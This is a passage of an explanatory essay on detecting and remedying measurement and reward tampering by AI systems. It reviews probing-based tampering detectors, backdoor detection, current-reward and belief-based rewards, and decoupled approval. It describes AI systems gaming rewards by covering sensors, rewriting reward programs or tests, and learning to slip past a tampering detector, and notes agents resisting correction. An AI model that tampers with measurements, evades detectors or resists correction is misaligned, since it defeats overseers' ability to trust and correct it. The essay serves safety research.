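| Generated stories | Probing for evidence | Better, as were dirtiness probing and PACE | Well short of a nearly perfect score |
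| Text properties | Probing for evidence | Better | Well short |
| Function correctness | The baselines | No other method beat them | Well short |

An appendix by Roger and colleagues gives vault scores of 0.93 for probing for evidence and 0.91 for dirtiness probing. A later paper, *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025), lists the originally reported scores for probing for evidence as 0.95 on the vault and 0.86 on the stories.

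Roger and colleagues contradict themselves about how good the vault result is. In their results section, they write that none of the methods comes close to the probe trained on the truth. In their summary table, they write that four methods come close to matching it, and in their discussion, they write that methods on the vault and the stories almost match such probes. The discussion is too generous about the stories, because the results section and the table both report a large gap there. For the vault, the disagreement is over a small range, because AUROC cannot exceed 1 and a method that scores 0.93 or 0.95 is therefore at most 0.07 below the probe.

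The methods scored best on the two datasets with at least some input tampering, modestly on the one with unusual causes and accurate checks, and poorly on function correctness, where nobody had altered anything. Four datasets are too few to show that the detectors respond to tampering in the mechanism test's sense, especially since the datasets differ in other ways. On function correctness, for example, the model has to work out which tests a program would pass without running it, and it predicted the readings poorly (an AUROC of 0.77, against 0.97 on the vault). Roger and colleagues don't know whether the methods failed there because of a real weakness or because the dataset doesn't resemble tampering.

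Some of the additional experiments on the vault are reassuring. The detectors scored about as well on programs containing kinds of action absent from the training data. When Roger and colleagues replaced the Python keywords with arbitrary letters, the scores hardly changed, which suggests that the detectors don't depend on the model's earlier knowledge of Python. The result also suggests that they rely on patterns in this dataset, and the templates could have produced patterns that a real incident wouldn't have.

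Probing for evidence of tampering failed on a variant of the stories that states outright whether the auditor will find such evidence, even though this should make the task easier. The probe could distinguish its training examples by learning "the auditor will notice something", which is true when tampering partly fails and false when it succeeds completely, so it treated completely successful tampering as honest. Training a whole model from scratch on the same examples worked much better, with some versions scoring between 0.9 and 0.95, presumably because that model hadn't already learned to focus on what the auditor would see.

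### A thousand good readings

An owner can't tell from an AUROC alone how many fakes will get through, because that also depends on how many fakes there are and where she sets the threshold. Suppose the vault company has 1,000 nights on which every reading was good, but the diamond was gone on 200 of them. A detector that flags 80% of the fakes and 10% of the real positives would miss 40 fakes and wrongly flag 80 real positives.

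| | Real positives | Fake positives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Flagged | 80 | 160 | 240 |
| Left | 720 | 40 | 760 |

The share of fakes falls from 20% among all nights to about 5% among those not flagged, but a third of the flagged nights were honest. If the detector outputs only "flag" or "don't flag", with ties counted as half, its AUROC is 0.85, about the level originally reported for the stories.

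The effect on incentives is larger than the table suggests. Suppose the company pays nothing for a flagged night. In the earlier example, the photograph satisfied the program on 99% of nights and honest guarding on 90%. The photograph then earns an average of 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.198 a night, and honest guarding earns 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. So even a mediocre detector can make tampering a bad choice, provided the system can't predict which fakes the detector will miss.

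The company also has to set a threshold without knowing which nights were fake. Roger and colleagues tried this on the vault dataset by assuming that the detector's scores formed two bell-shaped groups, with the fakes in the lower one. They aimed to let through 5% of the fakes, and their thresholds let through 3.8% with probing for evidence and 3.5% with dirtiness probing. They warn that real data may not fit this assumption, since several kinds of tampering could produce several groups.

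### Why tampering might be easier to find than other hidden facts

Detecting tampering is one case of eliciting latent knowledge, and Roger and colleagues think it may be easier than the general problem. They give two arguments for this, which they call quite speculative.

The argument for probing for evidence is that failed tampering leaves traces. If a system replaces the video from one camera but not from the other, the two will disagree. If an honest guard loses the diamond, all the readings will be bad. A model that predicts readings should therefore represent the possibility that a tampering plan leaves evidence, even when it predicts that the plan will succeed, and a probe might be able to detect this. The argument applies only if the measurement contains more than one bit of information, though a single camera can be enough if it records video and the fake video might look fake.

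This can fail in several ways. Some kinds of tampering might leave no trace even when they fail. An outsider's interference looks the same as the system's own, so a detector might flag a system that had protected a camera against a thief. The traces also become rarer as the tampering improves. Suppose a system tries to corrupt three sensors after a theft, and each attempt succeeds independently 90% of the time. In 1,000 such cases, all three attempts will succeed about 729 times, and the readings will disagree about 270 times. If each attempt succeeds 99.9% of the time, all three will succeed about 997 times, leaving only about three disagreements to learn from. Roger and colleagues suggest adding examples of partial tampering by people, or by a model rewarded for tampering in an environment where it can do little damage.

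Their other argument, which motivates exclusion fine-tuning, applies mechanistic anomaly detection to the reason the readings agree. On an honest night they agree because the diamond is there, and on a faked night they agree because of something else. Roger and colleagues imagine an assistant, "Rob the Robot", who knows only how the predictor works on trusted cases. Rob follows the calculation that predicts the shine reading and then guesses the other two. On an honest night, he recognises the step that normally indicates a diamond and guesses that the other readings will be good as well. On a faked night, he finds a calculation he has never seen and can't guess. This works only if the predictor uses the same diamond step for all three readings instead of predicting each one separately.

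In the vault and the stories, failed tampering leaves evidence and the readings share a cause. In the text dataset, the readings also share a cause, but they often disagree by chance. For function correctness, an innocent mistake can easily make some tests fail and others pass. The readings also may not share a cause in the model's calculations, because the model could check each test against the lines of code that the test uses without calculating whether the function is correct.

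These features also distinguish the task from weak-to-strong generalisation, the wider problem of getting a strong model to behave well when only a weaker supervisor can judge its work. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI studied that problem by using a small language model to supervise a larger one. The small model made ordinary mistakes, and training the larger one to be confident in its own answers sometimes improved its accuracy. This method assumes that the truth is more prominent in the larger model's calculations than the supervisor's errors are. That assumption is risky for a model that has learned to predict readings, because the readings will be at least as prominent as the truth.

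With measurement tampering, the supervisor would judge correctly if nobody had interfered with the measurements, so its errors come from interference rather than innocent mistakes. A detector can therefore look for signs of interference instead of for truth in general. This approach has a narrower range of uses, and nobody has yet found a precise definition that settles whether a given dataset has the right structure.

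### Later results

Daniels and colleagues reused the vault and the stories to test ACE, a method for training data that fit more than one rule. The trusted cases fit both "the readings are good" and "the diamond is there", so ACE trains two classifiers at once. Both have to be right on the trusted cases. ACE also trains them to disagree more confidently on the untrusted cases where they already disagree most. In this application, the same classifier always has to answer yes and the other no when they disagree, because the readings can be good without the diamond but are almost never bad with it. The classifier that answers no is the tampering detector.

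ACE doesn't use the readings on the untrusted set at all. It could therefore still work against a system that never leaves a failed attempt behind, where probing for evidence would have nothing to train on. Daniels and colleagues averaged each method over eight training runs:

| Method | Diamond vault | Generated stories |
|---|---|---|
| Probing for evidence, as originally reported | 0.95 | 0.86 |
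| Probing for evidence, as repeated by Daniels and colleagues | 0.985 | 0.961 |
| ACE | Within 0.01 of the repeated result | Lower than the repeated result, well above the baselines |

Daniels and colleagues suspect that probing for evidence improved because of small differences in how they trained the prediction model, such as its random starting point and the order of the data. The improvement doesn't come from a better method, and they caution against comparing their figures directly with the earlier ones. The rise from 0.86 to 0.961 reduces the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 14% to about 4%. If a random starting point can account for that, differences of a few hundredths between methods mean little unless one team has run them all under the same conditions.

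ACE makes its own assumption about the minimum share of untrusted cases on which the two classifiers should disagree. Daniels and colleagues set this minimum at 10%, roughly the actual share of fake positives among the untrusted cases, which a developer wouldn't know. In the text properties data, only 2% of the training cases are fake, so a 10% minimum would force the classifiers to disagree about honest cases too. Daniels and colleagues propose a way to estimate the minimum from unlabelled data, but describe their rule for choosing it as somewhat ad hoc.

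*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) examines whether trusted data can explain a model's behaviour in a new case. It uses influence functions, which estimate how much particular training examples contribute to an output. It tests the method mainly on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that someone has planted in a model to make it misbehave. On language models, the method's AUROC was consistently at least 0.98 across types of backdoor, including where attackers had disguised the model's internal calculations well enough to defeat detectors that read them. This is encouraging because all the probes above read such calculations.

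A score of 0.98 on backdoors still isn't comparable with 0.98 on the vault. An attacker chooses a backdoor's trigger, which can be unrelated to the task, whereas a model that predicts several readings of one diamond has to keep track of the diamond, and a detector can use that. Roger and colleagues also point out that trusted data in backdoor research, when available, usually resemble the clean part of the untrusted data. In their datasets the trusted cases are deliberately easier, so a detector must avoid flagging untampered cases merely because they are harder than the trusted ones.

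### When the system trains against the detector

In all these experiments, the fakes stay the same while the detector improves. Roger and colleagues didn't train any system to evade detection, and they list this as a limitation.

The thousand-nights example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that the 40 fakes the detector missed all used a planted rock of the right hardness, and the 160 it caught all used overwritten readings. If the company trains the system on what is left, the system gets a reward for planting rocks and nothing for overwriting. After enough training, every fake will involve a rock, and a detector that used to catch 80% of fakes will catch none. Roger and colleagues can accept some tampering during training, provided the detector keeps learning from its failures until the share of fakes approaches zero, but their fixed datasets can't show whether that would happen.

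Critics in online discussions have argued more generally that if tampering was the best way to earn reward before the detector was added, the best way afterwards may be something with most of the same effects that falls just outside what the detector recognises. Supporters reply that the calculations inside the model may be so different for tampering and for this alternative that there is no gradual route between them. That may be true of an overwritten printout, but it seems less likely for a photograph that a system can move a few centimetres at a time from the lens to the pedestal.

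The fake examples are also simple by current standards. In 2023, Roger and colleagues wrote their own templates and had GPT-4 make up stories, although they thought that models of the time could probably carry out fairly sophisticated tampering. Researchers now have real examples, such as the timer that o3 overwrote. A dataset of such runs would contain tampering by a system that had something to gain, which the function correctness dataset, the most realistic of the four, lacks.

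### Tasks without good measurements

Even a perfect tampering detector is useful only if the measurements would be right without tampering. Roger and colleagues claim that such a detector would be enough to elicit a model's knowledge of concrete outcomes in nearly all ordinary cases, provided people can measure those outcomes robustly. The online reviewer who found their distinctions too slippery also doubted this, arguing that nobody can construct robust and redundant measurements for most of the important tasks we would want very capable systems to do.

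Roger and colleagues give running a power plant as an example of a task that suits the method. A system might buy electricity and resell it instead of generating any, or hack the meters, but an owner can also measure the fuel burned, the heat produced and the current in the cables. The system would then have to fake the readings of many instruments at once. The outcomes also appear quickly, which matters because overseers usually have to judge an action within about a week.

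Research on AI alignment is their example of a task that doesn't suit it. People may be able to recognise a good finished solution but be very poor at judging the steps towards it. A system could then produce unhelpful work for months without tampering with measurements such as the reviewers' forms or the counts of finished papers, so a tampering detector would have nothing to find.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about which tasks matter. The reviewer is probably right about research, strategy and policy, where people disagree even afterwards about what a good result would look like. If a business strategy takes ten years to produce results, any reading available within a week is a forecast, which can be wrong without any tampering. Roger and colleagues' claim holds up better for physical and financial tasks, which include most of the cases where somebody would install a sensor. The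 owner of a vault, a power plant or a bank account can add instruments until an accidental failure of all of them is very unlikely.

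## Choosing a remedy once the case is classified

Once an owner has classified a case, such as a photograph placed over the lens, they still have to prevent it from happening again. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter prefer to change how the agent scores its plans, so that tampering gains it nothing, rather than rely on defences such as locking away the reward program or putting the lens behind glass. They don't expect isolation or encryption to keep working as agents improve, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way round most defences. Which change to the scoring works depends on what the agent altered.

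### When the agent rewrites the reward program

Suppose the guarding system can edit the vault's program so that it gives a reward of 1 for every image. An ordinary agent that plans ahead predicts that after the edit it will receive 1 a night without guarding anything. Under current-reward-function optimisation, the agent makes the same predictions about the vault but scores them with the current program. The predicted image shows an empty pedestal, for which the current program gives 0, so the edit earns 0 a night, compared with 0.9 for honest guarding.

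In the notation of the mechanism test, with t for the present and k for a later night, the two agents add up different quantities:

ordinary agent: R(O_k; Θ^R_k)

current-reward-function agent: R(O_k; Θ^R_t)

Only one subscript changes, so that the agent's score depends on the present program, Θ^R_t, instead of the later one, Θ^R_k. The agent can still change the later program, but no action can change what the present program was when the agent chose that action. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this solution. Everitt and Hutter think he may have been the first to encounter the problem, in 2007, while designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code.

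The agent has to be able to run the real reward program on situations it has only imagined. A model of the reward learned from experience isn't a safe substitute, because if the agent once edited the program by accident and received a reward of 1, a good learned model will predict 1 for doing it again.

Everitt and colleagues tested the idea on a board where movable words state which objects earn reward, a rule borrowed from the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. The words initially rewarded diamonds, but the board had more rocks. A standard agent soon learned to push the reward word and collect rocks, while an agent that followed the current wording collected diamonds. The standard agent received more reward, so comparing the agents by reward would have favored it, even though it was much worse at collecting diamonds.

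A designer also has to decide what the agent should assume about later changes to its reward. Suppose the owner plans to sell the diamond next month and have the system guard a ruby instead. If the system takes this into account, it will foresee neglecting the diamond, which its present program counts as a loss, so it has a reason to stop the owner from making the change. If it plans as though its reward will never change, it has no reason to interfere, but it also has no reason to protect the program from a thief. Everitt and Hutter note that in the gridworld where two special tiles reverse the value of rocks and diamonds, such an agent would walk straight across the tiles if that were the shortest route.

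Indifference to correction doesn't guarantee that a correction will arrive in time. Everitt and Hutter imagine an agent that is rewarded for each diamond it makes and can start a manufacturing process that nobody can stop. Even if the agent can predict that its user wants only a million diamonds, it starts the process because its present reward favours more.

### Why the same method doesn't work for a camera

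Scoring plans with the present program does not stop the system from preferring the photograph. The system predicts a 99% chance that the morning image will show a diamond if it uses the photograph, and the present program gives such an image a score of 1. The photograph therefore has an expected score of 0.99, compared with 0.9 for honest guarding.

In principle, a designer could hold the camera constant in the same way and ask what tonight's camera would show in each predicted vault. Everitt and Hutter say this would solve input tampering just as the original method solves reward-function tampering. But the agent would need a copy of the relation between the vault and the image, and no designer can list everything that could come between the pedestal and the lens.

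A camera simulator trained on old footage wouldn't solve this problem. If the simulator is accurate and is given a description of a room with a photograph of a diamond in front of the lens, it will output an image of a diamond. The designer would have to leave the photograph out of the description, which means deciding in advance what counts as part of the camera.

Coding agents are an easier case because their sensors are programs. A company can keep a copy of `tests.py` from before the agent started and run the finished function against that copy, so the agent gains nothing by editing the tests. SWE-bench does part of this by restoring its test files. The configuration file that defeated this safeguard shows that the copy has to cover everything that can affect the result, including files the benchmark never listed.

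### Scoring the record instead of the last image

The photograph works because the program sees only the morning image. In the later version of their paper, Everitt and Hutter also consider history-based rewards, which depend on the whole record of the agent's observations and actions:

R(o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, o_t)

At the vault, the record would include the command that lifted the photograph to the lens. A program reading this record could withhold reward for any image taken after that command until the arm had taken the photograph down. On the board with fake diamonds, a history-based reward could count the agent's visits to the tile that adds them. Once fakes fill the whole view, the latest image is useless, but earlier images still show whether the agent pushed the real diamond into the goal area.

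This assumes that the record contains evidence of the tampering and that somebody can write a rule to detect it. The arm could put a photograph in front of the lens using thousands of sequences of movements, some of which would look like dusting, and the record grows every night. If the rule detects only the sequences its author thought of, the arm can still earn reward by using the others.

Some records contain no evidence at all. If the arm opens a side door and a thief hangs the photograph out of sight, the record may be identical to one from a night when the arm let in a cleaner. Any reward computed only from the record must then be the same for both nights. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that when an agent can corrupt observations, in some circumstances no amount of data will distinguish the true state of the world from the alternatives.

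### Scoring what the agent believes

A system that plans already has a model that combines its observations into an estimate of what is in the vault. Belief-based rewards use that estimate. Everitt and Hutter, who call them model-based rewards in the 2019 version, credit the idea to Hibbard, and the calculation runs as follows:

1. The agent infers the present state of the vault from its past observations and actions.
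2. It simulates what would happen to the vault under each plan.
3. The reward function scores the simulated vaults, not the simulated images.
4. The agent carries out the plan with the highest total.

If the system hangs the photograph and stops guarding, its model predicts both a reassuring image and an empty pedestal. The reward function scores the pedestal, so the plan earns 0, compared with 0.9 for guarding. In the causal diagram, every path from the camera to a reward now runs through the agent's later actions. The camera can help the agent only by giving it information, so the agent has a reason to keep the lens clear.

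Step 3 is the hard part, because the reward function has to identify which of the model's internal numbers represent the diamond. People may be unable to interpret those numbers, and their meaning can shift as the agent learns. Everitt and Hutter add that the model may represent the camera's state alongside the rest of the room, with no clear boundary between them. If the reward function tracked "a diamond appears in the image" instead of "a diamond is on the pedestal", the photograph would be worth 0.99 again. Telling a direct translator from a human simulator in the SmartVault is the same problem, so belief-based rewards solve input tampering only for a designer who has already largely solved it.

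It also matters whether the reward depends on the system's current beliefs or its future ones. Suppose the system can erase its memory of a diamond theft. Its current model predicts that the diamond will be gone whether or not it remembers, so erasing the memory earns no reward. But if the reward depended on what the system will believe tomorrow, erasing the memory would earn a reward of 1. Everitt and Hutter compare this to Robert Nozick's experience machine, which lets people believe that the world is perfect, and they insist on using the agent's current beliefs about the future. In the later version, their algorithm keeps both the current reward function and the current predictive model fixed.

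### Cheating the world model

In the 2019 version, Everitt and Hutter claim that none of the agents they consider has an incentive to tamper with its own beliefs. This seems to conflict with practice, where agents trained inside a learned model often find plans that do well in the model but badly in the world. They cite Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 work on world models for this problem.

They attribute the conflict to where one draws the agent's boundary. Their claim is about the whole system, made up of a world model and a policy optimiser that searches for good plans. If we instead call the optimiser the agent, the world model becomes its environment. The optimiser's score comes from the model's predictions, so the optimiser gains from any plan whose value the model overestimates.

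A search can make rare errors matter a great deal. Suppose the optimiser compares 10,000 plans, and for one in a thousand the model wrongly predicts that the diamond is certain to be safe when the thief is certain to take it. Those ten plans have a predicted reward of 1, while honest guarding has a predicted reward of 0.9, so the optimiser will choose one of the ten even though the model is right about 99.9% of all the plans.

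Everitt and Hutter suspect that this failure is more benign than the others because it usually makes the agent ineffective, whereas an agent that has tampered with its reward often remains capable while it pursues the wrong goal. The owner loses the diamond either way, but here the lens is uncovered, so the next morning's image shows an empty pedestal and the engineer can use it to correct the model. She would not have that evidence if a photograph had covered the lens.

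### Correcting a badly chosen reward

None of this helps with the boat that circles the lagoon, since its score and any beliefs it has about the targets are correct. The boat is rewarded for the wrong thing, so the designers have to change the reward.

One remedy is to keep correcting the reward function while the agent works. In online reward modelling, people give feedback on what the agent does, and a learned reward function changes to fit their judgements. If the cleaning robot sweeps litter behind the cabinet, somebody looks there and marks the work down, and the robot no longer gets rewarded for hiding litter.

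That works because the person can look behind the cabinet. A rater who sees only the camera feed will approve of 99% of the nights when the system relies on the photograph and 90% of the nights when it actually keeps guard. Ten thousand more ratings would make those percentages more precise but just as misleading. The grasping robot learned its trick from raters who likewise saw only the camera feed.

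Giving the rater access to the vault is necessary but may not be enough, because the learned reward function also needs an input besides the camera images. Suppose raters open the door every morning for 100 days and label each night correctly. On 50 nights the diamond was there and the lens was clear, and on the other 50 it was gone and a perfect photograph of it hung over the lens. If the reward function receives only the images, it is trained on 100 identical pictures with 50 good labels and 50 bad ones, and the best it can do is assign a reward of 0.5 to each.

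Feedback is also something an agent can influence. In one of Everitt and Hutter's gridworlds, the agent can learn what its user wants by visiting an expert, who answers correctly, or a fool, who is happy with anything. An agent that takes all feedback at face value usually earns more by visiting the fool and then collecting both rocks and diamonds. Everitt and Hutter treat this as a separate kind of reward tampering and describe three remedies for it:

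- The agent plans with its present estimate of what the user wants and ignores the effect of future feedback. It then has no reason to seek out the fool, but it may still visit the fool by chance.
- The agent treats feedback as evidence of a fixed but hidden preference. It knows that the fool approves of everything, so it learns nothing from the approval. The designers have to specify how likely each answer is in each situation, including situations where the agent has tampered, and they can't learn this from data because nobody observes the hidden preference.
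- The agent works out what feedback it would have received under a policy known to be safe, and judges its actual plans by that. This requires a model that can answer such hypothetical questions.

Like the fool, a rater looking through a covered lens will approve whatever happens to the diamond. An agent using the second remedy would ignore that approval only if its designers had foreseen covered lenses.

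### Asking about one action while taking another

In decoupled approval, which Uesato and colleagues tested in REALab, a supervisor scores proposed actions by how good they would be in the long run. The agent tries to maximise this score one step at a time, as in the myopic training used in Camera Dropbox. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor about the other, and learns only from the supervisor's answer.

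Suppose the system can either guard the diamond, which deserves a score of 1, or press a button that adds 10 to whatever score the supervisor sends, which deserves 0. If the system asks about the action it takes, guarding earns 1 and pressing the button earns 10, so it learns to press the button. If it draws the two actions separately, there are four possibilities:

| Action taken | Action asked about | Score received |
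|---|---|---|
| Guard | Guard | 1 |
| Guard | Press the button | 0 |
| Press the button | Guard | 11 |
| Press the button | Press the button | 10 |

When each choice is equally likely, questions about guarding receive 6 on average and questions about the button receive 5. The button inflates both averages equally, so guarding still leads by 1, the true difference. Uesato and colleagues prove that this holds whenever tampering adds the same amount to every answer.

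Uesato and colleagues admit that the assumption is too strong for many real settings. Some actions might raise only the score for questions about themselves, for example by persuading the supervisor that pressing buttons is good. Suppose the button adds 10 only to questions about the button, and the system presses it with probability p. Those questions then score 10p on average, while questions about guarding score 1, so guarding scores higher only if the system presses the button less than 10% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method may still work if such actions are rare enough, but they leave the proof to later work.

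They trained two versions of the method on the task with the small apples and the locked door:

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Q-learning, approval of the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning, decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient, approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient, decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
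| True reward, received directly | 6% | 14.8 |

Replacing ordinary rewards with approval and optimising it one step at a time reduced tampering the most. Decoupling then cut the remaining tampering by about half in one version and two thirds in the other. The policy gradient version, which adjusts the probability of each action directly, tampered no more often than the agent with nothing to gain from it. The Q-learning version, which estimates the value of each action, also needed a correction for how often the agent asks about each action. Without that correction, it tampered in 19% of episodes. Most of the figures average only two training runs.

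The approval in this experiment came from a network that Uesato and colleagues had already trained on the true rewards, so the supervisor had the right answer at every step, which the vault's owner lacks. Their theory also assumes that the supervisor judges correctly and that corruption happens afterwards. Decoupled approval is therefore well suited to a system that changes scores after the supervisor has given them. It can help with the photograph if the supervisor reads and understands a proposal such as "hang a picture over the lens", but not if the proposal is a list of motor commands whose effects the supervisor can judge only by looking through the camera.

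### Training against a detector

A designer could also keep the existing rewards but subtract a penalty whenever a detector finds tampering. Uesato and colleagues tried this with a neural network trained on labelled examples. They reduced the agent's reward in proportion to the network's estimated probability of tampering, and ended the episode if that probability exceeded 50%.

The detector caught every episode with tampering when tested on a standard agent that hadn't contributed to its training data. It also cut accidental tampering from 6% to 2% when added to the agent that received its true reward directly. But a standard agent that trained against the detector eventually learned to get past it by spinning between the two blocks and moving each a little at a time, instead of carrying one block into place. This agent tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% of all episodes it did so without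 the detector ending the episode.

The percentages come from a 2020 experiment with an agent that pushed blocks, so they are weak evidence of how a language model would fare against a modern detector. More recent evidence is less direct but not reassuring. Further training only partly removed the misbehaviour of the coding models in Anthropic's 2025 study. OpenAI found less incriminating information in GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning than in its predecessor's, which, whatever the cause, leaves less evidence for a detector that reads the reasoning.

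Uesato and colleagues suggest using a detector to decide whether to deploy a system. This is safer than training the system on the detector's output, which would reward it for evading detection. If an engineer uses the same detector for both, the alarms may gradually stop during training, and she won't be able to tell whether the tampering stopped or only became harder to detect.

### The covered camera under each verdict

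The engineer who finds the photograph can now choose what to change. The table also includes an edited program, for comparison.

| Verdict | What to change first | What would leave the problem in place |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-function tampering: the system edited the program | Score plans with the present program | Adding cameras |
| Input tampering: the company wrote the diamond rule, and the system covered the lens for its reward | Score the predicted vault or the full record, and inspect the vault at random | Scoring plans with the present program |
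| Specification gaming: the company wrote the image rule, and the system covered the lens | Write the diamond rule and add an input that depends on the diamond | More ratings from people who see only the image |
| Habit: training selected the behaviour without foresight | Retrain with no reward for nights when the lens was covered | Changing how the system scores its plans |
| No tampering by the system: a thief or a falling poster covered the lens | Clear the lens and drop those nights from the training data | Changing the system's incentives |

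Inspections are the practical first step against input tampering, because few companies have a world model they can read. In the earlier example, inspecting one night in eleven was enough to remove the advantage of using the photograph over guarding honestly.

Fixing a gamed rule exposes the company to input tampering. Suppose the company replaces the image rule with the diamond rule and puts a scale under the pedestal. A system that then leaves a rock of the right weight there is getting a reward that the company has said it isn't due, rather than exploiting the wording. The company therefore needs to protect the new input as well as write the new rule.

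Most of the remedies above act on a system's plans, so a habit needs separate treatment. A system that hangs the photograph every evening without predicting anything has no plan to score differently, so the engineer has to change the rewards that produced the habit.

### When the verdict is uncertain

An engineer who can't tell which case she has doesn't need to bet on one. Everitt and Hutter point out that their remedies alter different parts of the agent's calculation. Current-reward-function optimisation determines which version of the reward function does the scoring, and belief-based rewards determine what it scores, so an agent can use both. The average nightly scores for the vault show why it should:

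| Plan | Later program, image | Present program, image | Later program, predicted vault | Present program, predicted vault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard honestly | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Edit the program to pay 1 for anything, and stop guarding | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hang the photograph, and stop guarding | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |

With either remedy alone, one kind of tampering still scores higher than honest guarding. Honest guarding scores higher than both kinds only in the last column, where the remedies are combined. The combination still won't correct a bad rule. If the rule accepts any diamond and the owner wants her grandmother's, a system that lets a thief swap the stone for another diamond gets full marks in every column. She needs feedback from people who can examine the stone, but then the system might again influence the feedback. Everitt and Hutter suggest combining their three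 remedies for that problem too, by letting agents built on each remedy vote on plans or veto one another's.

Some remedies conflict. A system that protects its reward program from thieves will also resist the owner's corrections, while one that ignores future changes to the program won't protect it or resist corrections. An engineer who is unsure of the classification should expect to correct the reward at least once, so she is better off choosing the system that doesn't resist and securing the program herself. She should also keep one check, such as opening the vault by hand, entirely out of training.
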